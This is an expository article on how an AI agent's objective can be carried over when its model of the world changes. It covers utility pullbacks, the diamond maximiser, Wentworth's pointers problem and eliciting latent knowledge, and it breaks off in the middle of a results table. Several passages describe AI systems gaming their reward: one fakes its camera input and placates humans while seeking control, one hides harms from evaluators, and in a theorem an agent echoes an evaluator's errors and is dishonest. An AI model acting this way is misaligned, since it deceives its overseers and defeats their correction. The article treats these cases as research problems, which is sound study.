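# Measuring how much an agent's objectives change under a change of representation

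## What does it mean to express the same objective in a different representation?

An objective is what an agent is meant to bring about, and a designer has to state it in terms such as locations, temperatures, atoms or sums of money. Those terms belong to a representation, the set of states or features in which a model describes the world. The representation is part of an ontology, the agent's whole model of what exists and how it behaves. An agent that learns may replace one ontology with another. Its objective then refers to things that the new model describes differently or leaves out, and someone has to re-express the objective before the agent can plan with it. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much the objective changes when this happens.

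The term "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Such a crisis occurs when an agent changes its ontology and its original goal may no longer be well defined. People have these crises too. LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, and with it the worldview their goals came from. De Blanc considered avoiding the problem by defining the objective over the agent's raw inputs, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent believes. He found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those effects.

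### States, rewards and policies

A *state* s is one possible configuration of the world as a model describes it, and S is the set of all states. A *feature* is a function f: S → ℝ that records one property of a state, so a model with k features describes each state by the list (f₁(s), …, fₖ(s)). The thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a textbook example, a grid four cells wide and three high with eleven open cells. Each state is the agent's position, described by two features, x and y. The agent starts at (1, 1), the bottom left corner, and receives +1 on entering (4, 3) and −1 on entering (4, 2).

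The simplest kind of objective is a *utility function* U: S → ℝ, which assigns a number to each state in S. An agent that is unsure which state will result ranks its options by expected utility, Σₛ p(s)U(s), where p(s) is the probability it assigns to state s.

Researchers usually express objectives about a sequence of events using a *Markov decision process*, the tuple (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). A is the set of actions, τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′ after taking action a in s, μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state or reward. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, the value in the grid example,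 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The return of a trajectory ξ is G(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The *expected return* of a policy, J(π) = E[G(ξ)], is the average return over the trajectories that π produces. Assuming every move in the grid succeeds and the run stops at the first reward or penalty, the shortest route to the good cell takes five moves and has a return of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, while the shortest route to the bad cell takes four moves and has a return of −0.99³ ≈ −0.970.

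*Regret* is the value an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, write it as J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), where the subscript on J identifies the reward function used to score the policies, and measure it relative to the range max J₁ − min J₁. An agent that never leaves its corner of the grid has a return of zero and a regret of 0.961 against the best policy, about half the range of 1.931. A reward function's policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J.

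All of this assumes that a sum of rewards can capture a goal. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* makes this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, but notes that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Many of the proposed measures use two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* of a probability distribution p is H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, and it measures how uncertain the outcome is. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

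The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), measures how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P. If a coin is fair but a model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If the two distributions are swapped, it is 0.53 bits. Because the order matters, anyone who compares two models this way has to decide which one to treat as the true distribution.

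Entropy also gives a standard measure of the information lost by merging states. In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) define the information loss of a function that carries a distribution p to a distribution q as H(p) − H(q). Merging two equally likely states loses one bit. If one of the two had probability zero, merging them loses nothing, since an observer still knows which one occurred. They proved that this is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions: losses add up over successive steps, a coin toss between two processes loses the weighted average of their losses, and small changes in a process make small changes in the loss. *The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021) extends the idea to maps with random outputs. These formulas don't include utility, so losing a distinction that the whole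 objective depends on counts as the same number of bits as losing an equally probable one that the objective never uses.

### Coarsening, refinement and replacement

Some changes of representation only change labels. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) labels the five cells of a grid first with the numbers 1 to 5 and then with coordinates. The numbers and coordinates correspond one to one, so both labellings make the same distinctions, and the objective carries over by relabelling.

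A *coarsening* merges states that were distinct, and a *refinement* splits one state into several. In the definition that Vereecken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a representation φ₁ is finer than φ₂ if φ₂ merges every pair of states that φ₁ merges, that is, if φ₁(s) = φ₁(s′) implies φ₂(s) = φ₂(s′). This ordering is partial. For example, a model that sorts objects by colour is neither finer nor coarser than one that sorts them by shape.

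Merging states and adding distinctions both require weights that the objective does not supply. The reward of a merged state is a weighted average of its members' rewards, and Vereecken and colleagues leave the weights free, so a single merger is compatible with many coarse models. Merging may also destroy the Markov property, because what happens next can depend on which of the merged states the agent was in. *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes that whoever adds a distinction must judge the relative weights of the new parts.

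*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes the distinction that the economists Karni and Vierø drew, in their work on growing awareness, between refinement, which divides the existing state space more finely, and expansion, which adds states outside it. A state added by expansion is not part of any earlier state, so it cannot inherit a utility from one.

In a *replacement*, the states of the new model are neither unions nor parts of the old model's states. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its states are the positions and velocities of atoms. For a gas of single atoms in equilibrium, temperature T follows from the mean kinetic energy per atom, K = (3/2)k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A model that kept only the mean energy of the region would be a coarsening, and the goal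 could still be expressed in it. A classical model that also tracked the atoms in the container's walls would be a refinement, and each new state would have the same temperature as the old state it came from.

Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, so its new model may not mention them. Something in that model has to represent temperature. One candidate is still the mean kinetic energy, converted to a temperature by the classical formula. Another is the thermodynamic quantity that determines which way heat flows between two bodies in contact. The two agree in a warm gas but not in liquid helium. According to neutron scattering data in *Microscopic dynamics and Bose-Einstein condensation in liquid helium* (2022), the kinetic energy per atom drops sharply at 2.17 K, where the liquid becomes a superfluid, and approaches 14 K (energy divided by Boltzmann's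 constant) as the liquid cools further. The classical formula gives a kinetic energy of about 3.3 K at the transition and zero at absolute zero, but in quantum mechanics the atoms are still moving at absolute zero.

Suppose the goal was to hold the helium at 1 K. An agent that translated this as "keep the mean kinetic energy at 1.5 K" would be aiming far below any value the experiments found in the liquid, while an agent that defined temperature by heat flow would have an ordinary refrigeration problem. The original goal doesn't determine which translation to use, because the two always agreed in the physics the designer used to write it.

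### The translation map and the pullback

Let O₀ be the set of states in the old model and O₁ the set of states in the new one. The designer has written a utility function U: O₀ → ℝ. A *translation map* φ: O₁ → O₀ sends each new state to an old one, and the *pullback* of the objective is the composite function U∘φ: O₁ → ℝ. Transferring the objective from the old model to the new one uses a map in the opposite direction because the agent values a new state by finding the corresponding old state and taking its utility.

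Often no single old state corresponds, so φ may be random. It then gives each new state t a probability distribution φ(s | t) over old states, and the pullback is an expected utility:

(U∘φ)(t) = Σₛ φ(s | t)U(s).

If a new state t corresponds with equal probability to an old state worth 1 and an old state worth 0, then t has utility 0.5. With n₀ old states and n₁ new ones, φ is an n₀ × n₁ matrix whose columns each sum to 1.

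For a refinement, φ is easy to choose because each part maps back to the state it came from. For a coarsening, φ spreads each merged state over its former members, and the weights that the merger left undetermined appear as entries in the matrix. For a replacement, the definition leaves φ open, and de Blanc chooses it by making each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible. With any φ, the pullback assigns a number to every new state, even one that resembles nothing in the old model, so having a number is no evidence that the old goal still makes sense there.

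### Four meanings of "how much did the objective change?"

One meaning concerns how much information a *round trip* between the two models loses. A second map, ψ: O₀ → O₁, runs from the old model to the new. Translating an old state forward by ψ and back by φ gives a distribution over old states. If nothing is lost, that distribution puts all its weight on the starting state. If the new model has merged two equally likely states, the round trip returns each with probability one half, so one bit of information is lost. This measure concerns only the states and does not use U.

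A second measure is regret, J₀(π*) − J₀(π̂), where J₀ is the original objective, π* is the best policy under it, and π̂ is the policy the agent adopts when it acts on the re-expressed objective. Regret is in the units of the original objective, which makes it the easiest of the four measures to care about. But it requires that the original objective can still score what happens. A modeller who simplifies a detailed model and keeps the original can meet this requirement. It is not obvious that the agent that has given up classical physics can, because it no longer believes that the states its goal was defined over are configurations of the world.

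The new model may also be unable to express a valued concept at all. Treat the concept as a set C of old states, such as those in which the region is at the right temperature. After a coarsening, the new model can express C exactly only if no merger joined a member of C to a non-member. Replacements have no such simple test. LessWrong's *ontology identification* discusses an agent whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, meaning carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The example was chosen for its crispness, but the difficulty remains because the agent's representation of carbon atoms may change over time. If no function of the new states picks out the right cases, a better choice of φ will not help.

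The last meaning is how much the admissible translations disagree. For a set of maps that satisfy the chosen conditions, the spread at a new state t is the largest gap between (U∘φ)(t) and (U∘φ′)(t) for any two maps φ and φ′ in the set. The two readings of temperature have a large spread in cold helium and none in a warm gas. Even with an explicit criterion, de Blanc's search for the best map between a four-state and a five-state model stopped at several different local optima. The spread depends on how strict the conditions are, and it is zero if they admit only one map, but that map may still be wrong.

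These four quantities can come apart, and a small value of one does not guarantee a small value of another.

### Changed wants in a fixed representation

All four meanings assume that the agent is trying to keep the same objective and has to express it in new terms. An agent's objective can also change while its description of the world stays the same, and much recent work on the values of AI systems measures that kind of change. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) compares a human value function f: X → A with an agent's value function g: X → A, both defined on the same set X of world states. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores language models before and after an intervention on ten dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and reports the distance ‖v_after − v_before‖₂. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) subtracts each value's score before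 alignment training from its score afterward, to measure how much training aimed at one value changes the others. Distances between reward functions, such as those of Skalse and colleagues, also compare objectives within a single representation, since both functions score the same transitions.

Subtraction works in these cases because the two sides share their axes. A utility function on O₀ and another on O₁ have no common domain, so their difference is undefined until a translation map φ pairs up the states. Suppose the agent's wants and representation change together, and it ends up with a utility function U₁ on its new states. We can check for a change of wants by comparing U₁ with U∘φ, but the result depends on φ. An agent that now regulates helium by heat flow has kept its goal under one map and abandoned it under the other. Distinguishing reinterpretation from a change of wants therefore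 requires a reason, independent of U₁, to prefer one φ.

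## Why does specifying human values depend on a choice of representation?

A designer states a goal in one set of terms, but a learning machine develops its own terms for describing the world. Before the machine can plan for the goal, someone has to find the goal's terms inside the learned model. Soares and Fallenstein call this the *ontology identification* problem in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. They ask how to identify the ontology of the goals in a given world model, and which types of world model make this possible. In the notation introduced above, the designer has a utility function on O₀, the machine has O₁, and φ is unknown.

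### The diamond maximiser

Human values are hard to state in any terms, so researchers began with the more clearly defined goal of making diamond, described above. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for the formula of an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer, an assumption that sets aside questions of efficiency. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, uses the same example and scores the agent by the number of carbon atoms bound in diamond, integrated over time.

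Even this goal leaves two gaps, according to *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment. First, the designer may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. A carbon atom has six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may be made of something still unknown. Second, even a designer who knows exactly what diamond is may not know how the machine's model encodes it.

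The gap between knowing what diamond is and finding it in a model is easiest to see in AIXI, an idealised agent Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that take in its actions and print its observations, which include a reward. A program l bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs get more weight, and AIXI discards any program whose output conflicts with what it has observed. It then computes the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon and takes the first action of the best one. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers have built approximations.

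Suppose a designer wants AIXI to maximise diamond instead of reward. AIXI's most heavily weighted programs presumably represent the environment somehow, but the designer knows only what their outputs mean, such as the bits arriving from a webcam. Nothing in a program marks which of its variables represent carbon atoms, or whether any do. In an extreme case described on Arbital, a program predicts the webcam well by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out the predictions. A utility function that counted diamonds would have to locate that civilisation inside the program, and then its concept of diamond.

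### Defining the goal over percepts

The designer could give up on finding diamonds and define the goal over the agent's percepts, meaning its raw observations. The objective becomes a function V(o₁, …, oₙ) of the sequence of observations, so it stays defined under any change of ontology. De Blanc considered this approach, using AIXI as his example, and rejected it.

If we treat percepts as a coarsening of the world, a value function V defined on percepts gives the same value to all histories of the world that produce the same observations. For example, a diamond and a good enough picture of a diamond can send a webcam the same image, and then no function of the image can distinguish them.

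An agent that maximises V has a reason to exploit such mergers. Soares imagines an agent that receives reward only when smiling human faces appear on its video feed. If capable, it would probably put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Penalties for tampering might prevent this for a while, but Soares expects that an agent that modelled humans as the controllers of its reward would placate them while looking for a way to take control. More elaborate sensors make deception harder but don't remove the motive, because the agent serves the designer's goal only if achieving that goal is the easiest way to get the reward.

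Soares supports the last point with an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. This is good evidence that a search can satisfy a measured criterion in a way its designers never considered. But an evolutionary search has no model of its designers, so the experiment provides no evidence about placating humans. That claim rests on reasoning about what a capable reward maximiser would gain.

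A commenter on Arbital's page defends a different use of percepts, in which the machine learns from them what words refer to. The mechanism that first taught it the meaning of "programmer" could then revise that meaning when its model of physics changed. The commenter thinks that writing diamond directly into a model of the world is an obvious dead end, and that the toy problem is misleading because it makes this approach look attractive. This criticism of the example is fair, but a machine that learns meanings from percepts still needs a rule for choosing a referent among all the things that could have caused those percepts. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

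### Fixing the model in advance

Another approach defines the goal in terms of the world and restricts the agent to models the designer can read. Arbital describes a variant of AIXI called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms and governed by physics as understood around 1900. Each atom has a known label for its element and a list of the atoms it bonds with. A short function can then count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms in any future the agent considers.

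Our universe is not among these hypotheses. Once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do in practice, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

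Admitting quantum universes as hypotheses does not help if the utility function stays the same. Let Q be the set of quantum universes. None of them contains the fundamental carbon atoms that the utility function counts, so U takes the same constant value c in all of them. If the agent's actions don't affect which hypothesis is true, the expected utility of an action a is

P(Q)c + Σₕ P(h)E[U | h, a],

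where the sum runs over the hypotheses h outside Q. The first term is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would if P(Q) were zero. It could be 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe, and the remaining one chance in a million would determine everything it did.

A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*. De Blanc proposed a formula for it in 2011 for models with finitely many states, although his method does not scale to large ones, so Arbital's later claim that nobody has a candidate formula is too strong.

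Rebinding can also require a judgement about value. An agent that learns about neutrons finds that some carbon atoms have two more of them than usual, and its old goal does not determine whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this with how much people should care about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, and then we learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them. Even if we knew every relevant fact about the chimpanzee's frontal cortex and its lack of recursive language, we would still have to decide how much those facts matter. A perfect match between the old model and the new one could therefore leave the utility of some states undetermined.

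The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would also need to find the programmers in its new model, and its definition of them may have been in terms of atoms. The problem can also arise without a revolution in physics. A practical agent would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings when it considers lift and atoms when it considers corrosion. It might well find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered any new particle.

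### The pointers problem

In the diamond example, the designer at least wrote down the original ontology, but nobody has written down the models in which human values are defined. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. A few variables in the model are observations, and most are *latent variables*, which the person never observes directly but infers because they explain the observations. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables. The person chooses the action a that maximises expected utility, E[u(X) | a], where X includes the latent variables.

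People want strangers to be happy, not merely to look happy, so u must depend on the true values of the latent variables. But these variables are parts of the person's model, and some may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, a machine built to help this person has no outcome to bring about. The *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to define "correspond".

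A machine could avoid the problem by maximising the person's estimate of u, but this would reward concealment. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If a genocide appears in few of the pictures, the person won't notice it, and the AI may learn that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. As an example with invented numbers, let u be 1 if no genocide occurs and 0 if one does. One plan carries a 5% risk of genocide and always reveals it if it happens, so the person's estimate averages 0.95. Under a second plan, genocide is certain and the news never covers it. If the person gives hidden genocides a probability of 1%, their estimate is 0.99. An AI that maximises the estimate chooses the second plan, whose true utility is zero.

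An ideal reasoner planning alone would not have this problem. If it will observe o after action a, then E[E[u | o, a] | a] = E[u | a], so it cannot expect to raise its later estimate of u without also expecting to raise u itself. The problem arises when the AI knows how the evidence came about and the person does not.

The AI also cannot infer all of u from the person's choices. Suppose u = v(X) + w(Y), where the person's actions affect X but not Y. Then E[u | a] = E[v(X) | a] + E[w(Y)], and the second term is the same whatever the person does. Someone who cares about distant strangers will behave exactly like someone who doesn't, if neither can affect them. A powerful AI might be able to affect those strangers, but it could not learn from any record of the person's choices how much the strangers matter to that person.

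The AI also has to plan with some model. If it uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes about what actions will do, and it may be unable to represent some actions at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker's model might not have been able to represent. If the AI uses its own model, it can predict better, but the variables that u depends on may be undefined in that model. Improving the AI's model does not solve this problem, because its designers cannot choose the person's model.

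The problem is worse when more of the things people value resemble ghosts rather than trees. Wentworth expects the concept of a tree to survive in a very different mind, because trees form a repeating pattern and examining one helps predict what others are like. Later work on natural latents is an attempt to turn this expectation into a theorem.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that human goals are coarse-grained, which gives a further reason to hope. People use a coarse-grained model to plan how to satisfy their hunger, for example. The paper recommends that machines which learn goals from demonstrations express rewards in terms of abstract states and the relations between them. It cites a 2016 study by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, who found that programs over abstract states captured much of how people infer each other's goals. A goal of this kind could survive a change in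 physics if the abstract states stayed the same. But the machine would still need to identify which detailed states count as satisfied hunger, and some abstract states, such as a happy ghost, may match no detailed state at all.

### What happens when a learner assumes the wrong concepts

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function R from a record ζ of their behaviour. In its Bayesian form, P(R | ζ) is proportional to P(ζ | R)P(R), and the standard method computes P(ζ | R) as if the person had planned with the true transition probabilities τ. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what goes wrong when the person planned with a simplified model τ̃, which they call a *construal*. Someone standing in a bike lane may not know what a bike lane is, and an observer who ignores this possibility could conclude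 that the person wants a bicycle to hit them. Their alternative infers the reward and the construal together:

P(R, τ̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, τ̃)P(R, τ̃).

They also give a bound on the harm. It compares the policy learned by modelling the construal with the policy learned by ignoring it, and limits the difference in their value on the true task to

γR_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖τ(· | s, a) − τ̃(· | s, a)‖₁,

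where R_max is the largest absolute reward and the maximum runs over all states and actions. The last factor is the mismatch, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it lies between 0 and 2.

The bound is informative only for small mismatches. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, it multiplies the mismatch by 90. Two policies on such a task can differ in value by at most 20, so the bound rules nothing out once the mismatch exceeds 0.22. A person who mistakes an unlocked door for a wall expects to stay in place when they would walk through, a mismatch of 2. For ordinary conceptual errors like this one, the evidence has to come from experiments.

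Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The mazes contained blocks three cells wide, some of which had passable cells called notches. Some simulated walkers used the notches, and others treated every block as solid. Combining these two construals of the maze with a preference for either pink or yellow gave four kinds of walker and, across the three mazes, twelve paths. The walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches could not reach pink in two of the mazes, so it went to yellow twice and pink once. From these paths, the standard method wrongly assigned yellow a higher value, with high confidence, while the joint method correctly assigned pink the higher value. The two methods did about equally well when the walkers understood the notches.

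A simplified calculation shows why the two learners differ. Suppose a walker heads for its preferred goal 95% of the time when both goals seem reachable, and that the learners consider only where each path ends. For a standard learner, the record of one pink and two yellow visits has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 0.002 if the walker prefers pink, and 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.045 if it prefers yellow. Starting from even odds, this learner assigns a 95% probability to a preference for yellow. A joint learner also considers walkers who ignore notches, for whom the two yellow visits were forced. For such a walker, the record has a probability of 0.95 if it prefers pink and 0.05 if it prefers yellow. If all four combinations of preference and representation are equally likely at the start, the joint learner assigns a 91% probability to a preference for pink.

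In a second experiment, 100 people watched replays of the paths and judged whether each walker knew about the notches and whether the walker preferred pink. Their judgements about preference were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's. People evidently allow for what others fail to notice, at least when they are asked about it, as they were here.

Both experiments supplied the right concept in advance. The joint learner could represent both notches and a walker who ignored them, so the walker's model was a coarser version of its own. The results show that ignoring a known kind of mismatch can reverse an inferred preference. The experiments did not test the situation in the pointers problem, where a person cares about something the learner has no concept of. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems and people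 must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values.

A robot can sometimes detect that it lacks a concept by estimating how well its own features explain what a person does. Bobu and colleagues (2020) tested this method on a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. Their model makes the probability of a demonstrated path ξ proportional to exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ)), where Φ lists the robot's features, θ sets how heavily each feature is penalised, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows those penalties. If a person steers the arm around a laptop and the robot has no feature for laptops, no choice of θ explains the detour well. The estimate of β then falls, and the robot learns less from that input instead of attributing it to the wrong feature.

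This comes close to measuring whether a representation can express an objective at all. However, β can also be low because the person was clumsy. It can be high even when the representation lacks a feature, if that feature happens to coincide with an available one in every demonstration the robot has seen.

### Asking the machine instead

If behaviour reveals too little, a designer might train the machine to answer questions about the things people value. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this in 2021 as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is to find a training strategy that makes an AI report what it knows, regardless of how training shapes its internals. ELK is ontology identification applied to questions instead of goals. If a machine could honestly answer "is this diamond?" about any state of its own model, its answers would provide φ for that concept, and a designer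 could build a utility function from them.

Two very different reporters can pass the same training. One translates the question into the machine's model and reports what it finds there, while the other predicts what a human evaluator would believe and reports that. Their answers agree whenever the evaluator is right, and the evaluator can only grade questions they can judge. A preference for simple reporters may not favour the translator. One reader points out in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* that a strong simplicity requirement could rule it out, because the translator may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor.

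Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized this worry as a theorem. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs with chance variables for the environment, decisions for the agent and a utility that represents the training objective. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine, Y, affects all three measurements, but the developers don't observe it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from Y to the utility, and the developers cannot check an answer about sunshine against the truth.

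An answer is *truthful* if it matches the actual value of the variable, and *honest* if it is the value that the agent's model rates most probable. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy stays optimal under every change in the distribution of the environment's variables. Friedl and colleagues first prove that if the agent's observations are enough to determine Y, then above some threshold of capability its best guess is always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers therefore also rewards honesty where developers can check the truth.

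Problems can arise when a fallible evaluator rewards an agent for answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. Random errors may do no harm. Suppose an agent is certain that a piece of code contains a bug, and the evaluator misjudges code 10% of the time at random. Reporting the bug earns the reward with probability 0.9, so honesty is still the better strategy. Now suppose the evaluator misses this type of bug 80% of the time and the agent has learned this. Reporting the bug earns the reward with probability 0.2, while calling the code correct earns it with probability 0.8. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own.

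The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case of an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares a utility function U that rewards the true answer with another, Ũ, that rewards the evaluator's answer. The two have the same optimal policies on every training distribution, so an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere performs perfectly in training. But the evaluator errs on some distribution outside training, where the agent repeats the error instead of reporting its own belief. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions may produce this agent. For example, an AI trained on correctly labelled code might learn to predict whether code works or whether an engineer would approve it. Both fit the labels unless the code contains a flaw that the engineer would miss.

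The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't apply to a strategy that favours honest agents for some reason other than their behaviour in training, because such a strategy is not indifferent. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine an AI's internal workings, as one way to build such a strategy, but they don't offer a solution of their own. The result about learnable mistakes needs further conditions. It holds for almost all environments in which there is a single decision and a single utility, the agent's answers affect only its reward, and the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment's variables.

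For ontology identification, the theorem's most important assumption is that the agent's model and the true model contain the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This amounts to assuming that φ is known. The theorem therefore shows that training on behaviour cannot guarantee honest answers even when there is nothing to translate. A difference of ontology would add a further difficulty. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be when a question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, as when an AI has to tell Wentworth's believer whether the ghosts are happy.

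## How can an old utility function be translated into a new model?

Translation is easier when a designer can read both models. For this case, De Blanc's 2011 method takes two models written as probability tables, computes a translation map φ, and uses the pullback U∘φ as the new objective. The method matches states by how they behave, so nobody has to find the goal's terms in the new model by hand.

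### Finite state models

In de Blanc's models, the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation. The next state depends on the action and the previous state, while the observation depends only on the current state. Both the next state and the observation may be random.

A model with n states consists of an n × n *transition matrix* Tˣ for each action x and an *output matrix* A with a row for each observation and a column for each state. Column j of Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action x in state j. Column j of A lists the probabilities of the observations in state j. The old model O₀ has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model O₁ has T₁ˣ and A₁.

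De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from their labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be such a matching.

De Blanc expects the third requirement to matter in practice because two models of the same reality should resemble each other. That assumption is safer for a corrected map of a building than for a change from classical to quantum physics.

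An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc also fits a random map ψ from the old states to the new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) The two maps should let either model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of action x on a new state, for example, the agent could translate the state with φ, apply the old model's T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with ψ. In matrix form this detour is ψT₀ˣφ, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. Let D(P‖Q) be the sum of the KL divergences between matching columns of P and Q. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

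Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

The last two terms differ from the formula printed in the paper, which has ψA₀φ and φA₁ψ, because those products are generally undefined. In the example below, ψ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so ψA₀ is undefined. The paper's prose describes the comparison de Blanc intended, in which the agent translates the state and then compares the observations directly, since both models share the same observations.

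In an early forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader asked why the method uses KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. The total doesn't depend on which model is called old, because each model supplies the true distribution in half of the terms. The asymmetry is between a model's own prediction and the one produced by the detour through the other model. The divergence is infinite if the detour gives zero probability to something the model predicts, but giving a little probability to something impossible adds only a little to it. The fitted maps therefore spread probability over several possibilities rather than exclude one that the model predicts.

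KL divergence has another drawback for an agent that changes its model repeatedly. It violates the triangle inequality, so the errors of two successive translations put no simple limit on the error of the combined translation. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares causal models at different levels of detail using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. With that distance, the combined error is at most the sum of the two separate errors.

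### A corridor that grows from four cells to five

De Blanc describes an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps any small change that lowers the total. In the best result from ten runs, φ sends new cells 1 and 2 to old cells 1 and 2, and new cells 4 and 5 to old cells 3 and 4. It splits new cell 3, the middle of the corridor, between old cell 2 (0.503) and old cell 3 (0.496). ψ sends each end of the old corridor to the matching end of the new one. It splits old cell 2 between new cells 2 (0.715), 3 (0.270) and 1 (0.014), and old cell 3 between new cells 4 (0.715),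 3 (0.283) and 1 (0.001).

If we write the utility function as a row of numbers U, the pullback is Uφ, and Uφψ expresses the pullback in terms of the old cells. Comparing Uφψ with U shows how much of the goal the round trip recovers. For the goal of being in old cell i, Uφψ is row i of the matrix φψ. (The paper prints 0.137 for one entry in the first row, but its maps give 0.001, and the column adds up to 1 only with the smaller number.) The table gives the results for the four single-cell goals and two others. Its last column shows the largest change in any cell's utility as a share of the goal's original range.

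| Goal | Utility of old cells 1–4 | Pullback to new cells 1–5 | After the round trip | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.014, 0.001, 0 | 1.4% |
| Cell 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 | 0, 0.851, 0.142, 0 | 14.9% |
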